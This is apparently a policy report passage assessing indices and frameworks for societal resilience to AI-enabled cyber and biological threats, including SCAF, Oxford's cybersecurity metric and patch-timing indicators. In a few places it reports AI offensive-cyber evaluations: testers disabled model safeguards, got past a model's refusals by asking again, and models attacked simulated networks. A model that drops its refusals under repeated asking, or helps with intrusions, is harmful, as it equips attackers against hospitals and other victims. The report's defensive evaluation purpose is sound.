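The publishers ask readers not to rely too heavily on the ranks. The IMF advises against using its index for ranking because several inputs record perceptions. It offers the index as a guide to areas for improvement. Zeng's team writes that it doesn't want to sort countries into paragons and laggards. Oxford Insights presents its index as a source of practical recommendations and accepts that governments can take different routes.

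Governments and the press use these rankings. One aim of Saudi Arabia's 2024 data and AI strategy is to rank among the top 15 countries in AI, according to Levy Yeyati. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* treats the country's place in the *Global Index for AI Safety* as recognition of major strides, and says the kingdom contributes 8.3% of the world's AI safety research. This misreads the index, in which 8.3% is the share of Saudi Arabia's own AI papers that deal with safety. The country had 217 such papers, less than 1% of the total for the 40 countries in the index.

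Levy Yeyati warns of "investing for the index", a case of Goodhart's law. He mentions Latin American governments that published AI strategies, often in English, with hardly any budget to carry them out, though he admits this evidence is anecdotal. Assessors who check only that a strategy exists would still count these.

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI provides more systematic evidence, covering 135 countries with data up to September 2025. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that more countries now have strategies, laws and policy commitments, but many lack the institutions and enforcement tools to carry them out. If so, having a strategy is becoming a weaker sign of capacity as more governments publish one.

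Levy Yeyati would keep a standard index as a baseline and add a second assessment that does not rank countries. All countries would measure the same foundations, then choose modules that suit their priorities, such as innovation or social resilience, and set their own weights. This would remove the incentive to outrank other countries, but it would also let a government leave out a module on which it expects to do badly. A country with poor social resilience, for example, would have an incentive to choose innovation instead.

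### What a high score says about resilience

The IMF describes its index as a measure of preparedness for AI adoption, which doesn't support Levy Yeyati's description of it as a test of whether a society would survive disruption by AI, with a strong focus on social protection and adaptable institutions. Social protection is one of eleven indicators in the dimension for human capital and labour markets, which gives it a weight of about 2.3%, slightly less than fixed telephone lines. Levy Yeyati also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the IMF index and the Oxford Insights index, which he presents as a test of whether governments can put AI to use. The two indices therefore give countries almost the same relative scores, which counts against his distinction between them.

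The index has some relevance to job loss because it includes indicators for retraining and social protection. Melina introduced it in 2024 alongside estimates that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies and 24% in emerging ones. Flexible wages also raise a country's score because they help companies adjust to new technology, but they may mean a pay cut for a worker whose occupation is shrinking. The IMF adds the caveat that centralised bargaining could promote retraining and protect workers' rights.

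Many of the inputs reward digitisation, which also increases exposure to cyberattack. Countries gain points in the IMF index when more people pay by phone and when public services move online, and Oxford Insights devotes a pillar to public sector adoption. Suppose that a health service triples the number of treatments that depend on its network, and trains its staff to halve the damage a network failure does per dependent treatment. Both changes would tend to raise a readiness score, but the expected loss from a failure would be 3 × ½ = 1.5 times what it was.

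Of the measures in these rankings, Oxford Insights' resilience pillar comes closest to measuring how prepared and resilient societies are for advanced AI. Iida and colleagues define it as the extent to which a government manages the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI adoption, including monitoring and preparing for new risks to national security. In this report's terms, the pillar mostly covers adaptive capacity, with some preparedness.

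The resilience scores give a different picture from the overall ranking. The United States ranks first overall and ninth for resilience. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall, scoring 97.27 for public sector adoption but 43.15 for resilience. Kenya ranks 68th overall, but its resilience score of 70.74 is the 18th highest in the world.

It is unclear whether the pillar would predict a good response to a shock. Finland, which is well known for its civil-defence shelters and emergency stockpiles, scores 62.00, below Kenya and Argentina. That may be fair, because the pillar concerns the management of AI's effects, which has little to do with shelters. Some of the evidence in the regional reports is again about documents and memberships. In sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues found 13 countries whose strategies commit to monitoring risks, but only four with a detailed method for assessing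 them, and they note that Kenya is the region's only member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A method for assessing risks is useful, but having one doesn't show whether staff could use it at short notice.

The best argument for taking readiness scores seriously is that competent officials, educated people and working institutions help in any crisis. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank working paper, gives this argument some support. It applies Bayesian model averaging to 67 historical, political and economic indicators, comparing thousands of statistical models to find the variables that keep appearing in the best ones. Countries with longer life expectancy, more higher education and larger economies in 1960 tend to have higher IMF scores today, and countries with a history of revolutions and coups tend to have lower ones. A high score is therefore partly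 a sign of long-standing stability and education, which would help a hospital under attack.

But if long-standing state capacity helps, an official could measure it directly, without counting phone lines and tariffs. The argument also works better for the gap between Denmark and South Sudan than for the order of the top twenty, where nearly every country has capable institutions. It is weaker for a country whose recent policies raise its score above what its income would predict. A World Bank blog post names Rwanda as the only low-income country to outperform in this way, and mentions its Responsible AI Office and privacy laws. Both may be good for Rwandans, but a privacy law doesn't provide engineers to repair a failed network, and Oxford Insights gives Rwanda 33.92 out of 100 for AI infrastructure.

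The claim that general capacity carries over to a new kind of shock needs testing, and COVID-19 provided such a test for the Global Health Security Index. All three AI rankings predate the major AI incidents of 2026, so researchers could at least compare the scores with how countries coped, if enough countries had to respond to similar incidents.

For now, the separate indicators are more useful than the total score for assessing resilience. An official could extract four entries from the IMF's data that are plausibly linked to a society's ability to cope: secure servers, social protection, retraining policies, and the joint entry for government effectiveness and accountability. Together they make up about a fifth of the score. The figures would still describe 2023, and none would show whether a hospital has ever tried to restore its records from backup.

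## Indicator frameworks built for AI-enabled threats

Those four entries could apply equally to a flood or a cyberattack. Some researchers have instead started from a particular AI-enabled attack and worked out what a country would need to withstand it. One of the most detailed results is the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF), which Gandhi and colleagues published in September 2025.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote their paper because AI companies judge risk mainly by testing what a model can do, while the harm also depends on where people use it. A model that helps to write malicious code is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals run ten-year-old software than to one with up-to-date systems. They call the shortage of evidence about these local conditions the "context gap", a term from earlier work on evaluating AI.

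### From a threat to a list of indicators

An assessor using SCAF first defines the quality to be measured and the conditions that should produce it, based on hypotheses about how an attack would cause harm. The assessor then chooses measurable proxies for those conditions.

One hypothesis about a biological attack might be that an attacker designs a dangerous virus with an AI model's help and orders the DNA from a commercial supplier. If the supplier checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences, it can refuse the order. A legal duty to screen DNA orders is therefore a sensible indicator, and an assessor can check in an afternoon whether a country has one.

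Gandhi and colleagues sort their indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. In an earlier workshop abstract, Gandhi and colleagues had used different categories, one of which was "transformation potential", for changes that reshape a system permanently. They later moved such changes into adaptive capacity. The main indicators for the two threats in the prototype are:

| Category | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological attack |
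|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on the internet and online banking; number and severity of attacks | Hospital capacity; population health; crowding and travel; extremist groups; access to weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Tracking of and response to incidents; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software fixes | Emergency plans and services; disease surveillance; stockpiles of medicines and vaccines; trained responders |
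| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; security rules for critical infrastructure; public understanding of AI | Screening of DNA orders; sharing of information on threats; preparedness of citizens |
| Transformative changes, within adaptive capacity | AI tools that find and repair flaws on a large scale | AI-enabled disease monitoring and early warning |

Some vulnerability indicators apply to both threats, including three direct measures of state capacity: national income, tax revenue as a share of GDP and the impartiality of public services.

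The framework does not specify who supplies the data. Officials or outside experts could fill in questionnaires, or an assessor could use published statistics. Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as only indicative and leave the evidence for each one to future work.

### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the prototype on Australia, because they knew its AI policy well and expected the data to be public. They used government publications, academic studies and international indices. The most useful was the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well countries can prevent and handle epidemics and publishes its detailed scores. Some of the figures they collected were:

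| Measure | Australia | Available comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.50 | OECD average of 4.6 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 3.2 | OECD average of 4.0 |
| Businesses with ten or more staff that had a cyberattack | 30.5% | OECD average of 19.5% |
| Health supply chains, including stockpiles | 61.1% | 15th in the world |
| Oversight of research with dangerous uses | 50% | 2nd in the world |
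| Developers on GitHub | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
| Government bodies meeting required cybersecurity practices in 2024 | 15% | None |

Several of these indicators are hard to interpret. On healthcare capacity, the Global Health Security Index ranks Australia fifth in the world, but it has little more than half the OECD's average number of hospital beds. The high rate of cyberattacks could mean Australian businesses are easy targets, or that they are better at noticing attacks. Australia is in the top tier of the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, even though 85% of its government bodies fell short of the required practices.

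The clearest gaps are in preparation for chemical and biological attacks. Australia doesn't require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. One study cited by Gandhi and colleagues describes Australia's stockpiles of medical countermeasures as generally too small. Another reported that the defence force's health command had run no chemical or biological course since 2012. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had held such training in the previous year. Yet Australia scores 100% for its epidemiology workforce, because the index gives full marks for one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people.

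The evidence for a gap in the cybersecurity workforce is weaker. The trial's only count of workers is the number of GitHub developers, few of whom work in hospital cybersecurity. Gandhi and colleagues seem to infer the gap largely from the 15% figure, but a government body with enough specialists can still miss a security standard because its managers won't pay for new software. Another entry also uses weak evidence. Its assessment of Australia's health plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents includes a B-minus against a NATO standard, given by "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model.

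Gandhi and colleagues' finding that no cybersecurity index had usable sub-indicators may no longer hold. The National Cyber Security Index (2026) breaks down Mexico's score of 61.67 into separate items, each with its criteria and accepted evidence. Mexico gets 12 of 15 points for cybersecurity policy, including all three for appointing a national cybersecurity leader. But a law or an official strategy is enough to earn those three points, so some of the added detail is only about documents.

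### Good enough compared with what?

Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no total score and could not say whether its resilience was good enough, because they had neither an ideal level nor the same data for other countries to compare it with.

Ranks and averages are poor substitutes for a baseline. Australia ranks second in the world for oversight of dangerous research with only half the available marks, mostly because other countries do so little. The OECD's average number of hospital beds only describes what rich countries have, which may not be enough for an engineered epidemic.

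The 15% figure is easier to judge because the Australian government set the requirement itself. Readers do not need data from Denmark to see that most government bodies failed to meet it. The figure does not show whether the requirement is strict enough to protect against attackers who use advanced AI.

A baseline for stockpiles has to come from a scenario, because planners can't work out how much medicine to buy from a supply-chain score of 61.1%. If they expect an attack to cause 3,000 cases a week, and manufacturers need eight weeks to deliver more medicine, the country needs 3,000 × 8 = 24,000 courses of treatment in stock. If it has 10,000, it is 14,000 short, whatever its rank. Planners could disagree about the 3,000, but the number of cases matters to patients.

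### Setting safeguards and planning spending

Gandhi and colleagues propose that AI developers use SCAF when deciding on safeguards. A developer could run more tests before releasing a model in a country with weak cyber defences, or make the model refuse more requests there. A model with some offensive skill might need less attention in a country with strong defences.

Adjusting safeguards by country works badly for threats that cross borders. A criminal in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a poorly defended one, so the developer needs to know how resilient the victims are, and they could be anywhere. Stricter refusals in the weaker country might also stop its security staff from using the model to find flaws. And once a developer has released an open-weight model, it can't vary the safeguards by country. The proposal makes more sense for harm that stays within one country,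 such as scams in a language that few outsiders speak.

The other proposed use, planning public spending, is more convincing. Many of the measures on the list, such as stockpiles and better security in government departments, would be worth having even if AI adds little to the danger. Officials can also use the assessment to see where they lack data, but not to decide how much to spend on each item, because that again requires a baseline.

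Both uses inherit the framework's weaknesses, including the overlap between its categories. In the Australian trial, the same 100% score for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping and adaptive capacity. This is harmless in a list of findings, but a total score would count it twice.

SCAF is also a snapshot, and attackers' tools are changing quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes AISI's tests on a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the results don't show that the models could evade a capable security team.

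Even so, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. He admitted that the rest of his advice on defences was familiar. This suggests that SCAF's cyber indicators may last longer than any pass mark set for them. How quickly a hospital installs software fixes will still matter next year, but a five-day delay that was tolerable in 2025 may not be by then.

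The framework omits loss of control because Gandhi and colleagues decided that the concepts were not yet clear enough for assessing a whole society. The two threats it covers came from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and from the thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies, so the companies had a large influence on which dangers were included. The four authors wrote in a personal capacity and had worked at an Oxford research initiative, GitHub, Microsoft and AISI.

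The paper itself raises this concern, citing the criticism that lists of AI's effects encourage people to trade off unlike harms and leave developers to decide which ones count. It proposes involving the affected communities in choosing the risks. That would make the choice more legitimate, though people may well choose harms they already know, such as fraud, over an engineered epidemic, which nobody has experienced.

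### Oxford's cybersecurity readiness metric

The indicators from the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) cover only cybersecurity and rely on evidence gathered at in-person meetings. Oxford Martin School's *GCSCC creates AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2023) announced that the UK government had funded the work. The centre published the indicators on 31 March 2026, after two years of research and consultations with more than 200 experts.

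GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026) contains 59 indicators in ten areas:

- national strategy and governance
- incident prevention, detection and response
- legislation and law enforcement
- regulation
- standards and the market for security products
- practices within organisations
- public awareness and behaviour
- trust in digital services
- education and professional training
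- defence and intelligence

These frameworks cover attackers who use AI, weaknesses in the AI systems that a country adopts, and AI tools for defence. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could therefore appear in an assessment both as a target for AI-assisted criminals and as the owner of a system they might tamper with.

Despite its name, the metric has no levels or scores. Each indicator is a statement that participants compare with their country's situation. One, for example, is that victims of AI-enabled cybercrime have effective ways to report it. These statements describe the ideal state that SCAF lacked, but often vaguely. Several call for laws or strategies to change "if necessary", and participants have to decide what is necessary. Without levels, it is also hard to tell whether a country has improved between two assessments.

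Twelve of the 59 indicators use some form of the word "consider". One requires that legal and regulatory bodies have considered how AI could help them deal with cybercrime, which they could do by holding a meeting. Other indicators concern results, such as whether ordinary people follow safe practices or whether enough students take relevant courses to meet employers' needs. These are more useful, but officials can't determine by discussion whether they have been met. At a workshop in Pretoria in November 2025, South African participants told GCSCC that the metric needed effective ways to measure its national indicators.

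Three countries have tried the metric, all while it was still a prototype. The first trial was in Mongolia in February 2025. According to GCSCC's *First Trial of AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric Completed in Mongolia*, the centre's researchers led a one-day discussion of the indicators with people from government, regulators, industry, civil society and universities. Covering all 59 of the current indicators in eight hours would allow about eight minutes for each.

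Cyprus followed in March 2025 with two days of focus groups at its Digital Security Authority. GCSCC's *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness* lists police, defence officials and operators of critical infrastructure among the participants. In October 2025, GCSCC tested the metric at a two-day event in Mexico City that also included speeches and presentations. These accounts describe the participants and discussions but don't report how ready any of the three countries was.

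After the Mongolian trial, the centre's researchers wrote a report with recommendations for the government and collected testimonials over the following 12 months. GCSCC's later review, *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments*, credits the trial with moving discussion in Mongolia from introducing AI towards questions such as the risks of depending on foreign services. It also mentions a new AI Academy and the government's decision to make 2026 the "Year of Big Data and AI".

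The trial may have helped, but Mongolia was already preparing an AI strategy at the time, and many governments became more interested in AI that year without such a trial. The Oxford centre was also reviewing its own work, using the views of participants and stakeholders. According to the review, tangible effects will take time. A better test would be whether Mongolia acted on specific recommendations in the report that it would otherwise have ignored.

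### How each framework treats incident response

SCAF and the Oxford metric differ most clearly in what they count as a good response to a cyberattack. For Australia, Gandhi and colleagues recorded that a national centre coordinates responses around the clock, that the government issued a cyber response plan in June 2025, and that businesses and officials can share data on threats in real time. An outsider can check all of this, but none of it is specific to AI, and Australia might have made the same arrangements without language models.

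The five indicators on incident response in GCSCC's metric are more specific. National response plans should cover AI-related risks, and the response system should have the resources and up-to-date abilities to manage them. The country should also have considered using AI tools in its response, included AI in its crisis planning, and arranged for sectors to share information. A workshop could reveal problems that no public document mentions, such as a response team that has the right software but nobody trained to use it. However, some participants may run the services under discussion and may not want to criticise them in front of colleagues.

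Neither framework measures whether the response would be large enough. Suppose the Friday-night ransomware hits forty hospitals at once. Each needs five specialists for three days, and the national team has sixty. The team can help 60 / 5 = 12 hospitals at a time, so it needs four rounds, and the last four hospitals wait until the tenth day. A country could have the 24-hour centre, the plan and the AI tools, and still leave those four hospitals on paper charts for more than a week. To measure this, an assessor would need the size of the team and a scenario to compare it with.

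### Working backwards from a crisis

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) collect varied scenarios for four threats (AI-enabled biological attacks, AI-enabled cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power) and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each scenario. They don't try to estimate which crisis is most likely.

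To avoid picking only familiar crises, they describe scenarios by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations for every threat. They warn that 12 of 15 US planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of national capabilities. This partly answers the question of who chooses the risks, since readers can see the rule behind the choice, but someone still has to choose the four threats and the three features.

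A capability here is an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, raters decide whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A "no-regret" capability is one that helps in many scenarios without doing too much damage:

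no-regret score = share of scenarios where the capability applies, effectiveness ≥ 2 and side effects ≤ 2

Suppose shutting down rented computers applies in six of eight scenarios and is at least moderately effective in five of them, but has severe side effects in two of those five. Its no-regret score is 3/8, or 0.375. A government that cares only about decisive action can require an effectiveness rating of 3 instead, without asking the raters to redo their ratings.

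In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most scoring rules. Such coordination was useful almost everywhere but seldom ended a crisis by itself. When only decisive actions counted, mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, while containing AI models already in use rose to 0.32, the highest score under that rule.

The pilot also covered loss of control, which SCAF left out. In one such scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute, so failing at any of those 12 could ruin the response. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise in cyber and biological crises than in loss of control.

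These results are very preliminary. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and had at most two ratings for each judgement. They describe the rankings as tentative. The method provides a kind of baseline, because a government can compare the capabilities it has with those a scenario requires. But the ratings record only whether a capability is needed, not how much of it is enough, so they wouldn't show that sixty specialists are too few for forty hospitals. Mengesha and colleagues leave it to later work to audit which capabilities governments actually have.

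### What companies contribute

Some ways of coping with an AI failure depend on companies. If a hospital's AI agent starts cancelling operations, staff can stop it quickly only if the supplier has given them a way to do so. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted SCAF to companies that supply AI agents. They argue that loss of control is easier to define at the company level because experts have already recommended specific precautions for agents.

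This version has 16 indicators. Those for vulnerability include how widely a company's AI agents are used and how much they can do without approval. Those for coping capacity include ways to halt an agent and repair the damage. Those for adaptive capacity include reporting incidents publicly and paying outsiders who find flaws.

They tried it on 21 public Microsoft documents, searching for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strong where safety also helps sell products, as with security software and identity checks for agents. It was weaker on firm limits, duties to shut agents down in an emergency, public disclosure of incidents, and help for people harmed. Many high-risk uses triggered an internal notification instead of a ban.

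The indicator on risk thresholds had 25 passages, the most of any, and error repair had 15, yet Microsoft's commitments in both areas were among the weak points. Simons and colleagues read the passages rather than just counting them, because a company can write about a danger at length without promising to do anything about it. They haven't yet tested whether other readers would classify the passages the same way. Their results also cover only what Microsoft discloses. The company may have an emergency shutdown procedure that it has never published, or a published one that doesn't work.

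AISI is in a better position to gather information that public documents leave out. It says its Societal Resilience Team plans to map where people use advanced AI, including uses their employers haven't approved, and to study which groups and systems are most at risk. The team also plans to develop indicators that track risk over time and to test which protective measures work. The plan doesn't list any indicators or pass marks, so a hospital or ministry couldn't yet apply it as a framework. But data on unapproved use would fill a gap in all of these frameworks, because a hospital can't plan for an AI tool's failure if its managers don't know that staff use it.

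## Candidate indicators for cyber, biological, information and economic shocks

The frameworks for AI-enabled threats mostly list indicators without giving data for them. Before collecting the data, an assessor needs to know whether each indicator measures an input, performance or an outcome. Inputs are what a society has put in place, such as a recovery plan or a team of specialists. Performance is how well people carry out a task, measured for example by how many hours a hospital takes to restore its patient records. Outcomes are the harm a real shock does, such as cancelled operations or stolen money.

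Outcomes matter most, but they arrive too late and can be hard to interpret. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises the latest annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, which covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025. In that year 69% of ransomware victims said they hadn't paid, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to almost $140,000. These figures don't capture the disruption an attack causes, since a hospital that refuses to pay may still spend weeks rebuilding its systems. Other measures worsened. Ransomware's share of all breaches rose from 44% to 48%, and Verizon (2026) also reports that insurable losses in cyber claims rose from about $60,000 to about $100,000 between 2019 and 2024.

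A hospital can check inputs, such as whether it has a recovery plan, at any time, but having a plan doesn't show that it works. Performance measures are the most informative before a crisis because a hospital can take them on an ordinary weekend and the results can reveal a failure. For example, a test might show that restoring records takes 50 hours when the plan allows eight.

A trial of restoring data from backups has to resemble a real attack. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that ransomware groups in 2025 targeted backups and deleted copies from cloud storage (Kutscher, 2026). If a hospital restores its records from an intact backup in six hours, that doesn't show how it would cope if attackers had deleted the backup.

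### How quickly attackers strike

Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch that repairs a software flaw to the first known attack using that flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the mean as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative mean indicates that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released.

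Kutscher takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The mean alone can't show that. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth flaw 88 days before it:

mean = (9 × 2 − 88) / 10 = −7 days

In this example, a hospital that patched within a day would have been safe nine times out of ten. The share of flaws that attackers exploit before the patch would be a better guide than the mean.

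Patching is still useful when the number is negative, because more attackers usually follow the first. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards.

Publishers also choose different start and end points for their measurements. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, so the result partly depends on how quickly officials update the catalogue. Rapid7 also counts the newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited, which rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

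AI may soon make a patch's release the wrong point from which to measure how quickly organizations install it. Firefox is an open-source browser, so a repair can appear in its public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that installed every update on the day it came out would still have been exposed for a while beforehand.

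The 2025 figures provide little information about AI, however. Kutscher does not attribute that year's breaches directly to AI, and blames most of them on ordinary human and system failures. Verizon notes in its press release that its data predate the latest advances in frontier models. Both sets of figures are best treated as a baseline for 2026.

When an attack comes before the patch, a hospital depends on detecting the intruder. The median detection time in Mandiant's investigations was 14 days in 2025. SecurityWeek gives earlier medians of 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024, so detection is much faster than a decade ago but has slowed since 2023. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations, up from 43% a year earlier.

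This is a performance measure, but attackers influence it too. The count stops when the victim receives a ransom note, so a year with many quick ransomware attacks could lower the median without any improvement in detection. In espionage cases, where the intruder wants to stay hidden, Mandiant's median was 122 days. Fourteen days is also very slow compared with how quickly criminals can hand over access to a network. Those who break in often pass it on to a second group, and Mandiant's median time before they did so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

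### How quickly defenders repair

Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations covers flaws in the US catalogue, which are the ones most worth fixing. Organisations fully patched 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Because most of the flaws were not fully patched, the median probably describes mainly those that were.

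The security company Qualys supplied repair records for the same study, yet Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of nine days and says it held steady. Neither Qualys nor CyberScoop's account explains the difference. One possible reason is that Qualys counts each affected machine, while Verizon counts an organisation's flaw as closed only after the last machine is repaired. If a hospital repairs 60 of its 100 vulnerable computers within nine days and the last on day 43, both figures are correct, but an attacker may need only the last unrepaired computer.

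Abbasi's other figures are more useful because they cover the repairs from start to finish. In 2025, 35% of affected instances were still open four weeks after the flaw entered the US catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of being closed soon.

The workload grew much faster than the delays. Qualys recorded 68.7 million instances of these flaws at the start of its four-year series and 527.3 million at the end. Organisations repaired more than ever, including 63.7 million instances that they fixed before the flaw reached the catalogue, 30% more than the year before. But those early repairs fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, but the published totals don't show how much. Abbasi concludes that no number of extra staff could close the gap and that organisations need automatic repair, but Qualys sells products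 that do this.

AI is likely to increase the number of security patches that organizations have to install. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox team fixed 22 security flaws with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and then 271 in a single release with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed flaws after Mythos. Each Firefox fix makes the browser safer, but hospitals still have to install it, so the median time to patch could get worse even in a year when software improved.

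Time to patch cannot be measured for systems whose manufacturers have stopped issuing fixes, so the share of essential systems that are out of support is a separate indicator. UK government auditors count such legacy systems. A simple percentage gives an old scanner with no network connection the same weight as an old login server that anyone on the internet can reach. It also depends on a complete inventory. A hospital that finds twenty forgotten unsupported machines will score worse, even though it now knows more about its systems.

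### The adaptation buffer

Whether 43 days is too slow depends on how much time defenders have. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the limited time between a capability appearing in the leading models and becoming widely available, when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

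Toner distinguishes policy aimed at the most capable AI models from policy aimed at a fixed level of ability. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so a government concerned with the frontier has only a few companies to watch. But a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. Within a couple of years, something that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop with a good graphics chip. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Trying to keep such an ability rare forever would become steadily more invasive and less effective, so she would use the time before it spreads to strengthen defences.

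Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define it as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent, and Toner's buffer adds a deadline for doing so.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier. Earlier forecasting helps because her buffer starts when there is a clear forecast, which may come before any model can do the task. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help.

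Researchers cannot determine the date of a clear forecast directly, so they measure the lag between closed and open-weight models instead. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at about three months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability and checks when closed models first reached the open model's score. The average gap on that index was 8 points in the May 2026 analysis.

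AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month and seven-month figures come from different tests.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because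 it has only a few such networks and they lack active defenders.

There is a newer value. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a cyber lag of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. This doesn't show that defenders have gained time since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. The choice of test matters a great deal:

- Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On that test alone there would be no buffer at all, though Z.ai supplied the scores itself. On a test of developing attacks from real flaws, GLM-5.3 came behind both.
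- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found another Chinese model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models.
- *How far behind are open models* argues from a comparison of private and public benchmarks that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it admits that the data are imperfect.

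The lag is also backward-looking, because it gives the age of the closed model that today's open model has matched. Hospitals need to know when an open model will match today's best closed one. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. Open models might take much longer than seven months to repeat those jumps. Or, as Toner worries, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers better at hacking.

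Criminals who can get round the safeguards on a closed model don't have to wait for an open one, so their delay is shorter than the lag between closed and open models. Open models still make misuse easier and cheaper. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. A full run on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

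The buffer helps only organizations that can act during it. Mozilla had early access to Mythos and engineers who could fix the vulnerabilities it found. A small hospital has neither and must wait for its suppliers to issue fixes, so its buffer may be weeks shorter than the published one.

### A worked example with 120 days

Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders have a buffer of 120 days. On the first day they know which flaws the coming models will exploit, every flaw has a patch, and every hospital is unpatched. If hospitals fix half of the remaining systems every h days, the share still exposed after t days is:

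share exposed = (½)^(t/h)

If hospitals take 60 days to halve the number of exposed systems (h = 60), the 120-day buffer contains two halvings, and 25% of the systems are still exposed when attackers get the capability. With h = 30 there are four halvings, which leave about 6% exposed. Repairing twice as fast therefore cuts the remaining exposure to a quarter of what it would have been. If the buffer shrinks to 60 days, the faster hospitals have 25% of their systems exposed when it ends, and the slower ones have 50%.

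The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that the last systems are as easy to fix as the first. Abbasi's data show otherwise. If 35% of instances are open after 28 days and repairs continue at the same pace, only about 1% should be open after 120 days, but 9% have no near-term prospect of repair.

Suppose that 9% of the hospitals' systems can't be patched at all, perhaps because they are past support. Then the share exposed after 120 days is:

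- halving every 60 days: 9% + 91% × 0.25 ≈ 32%
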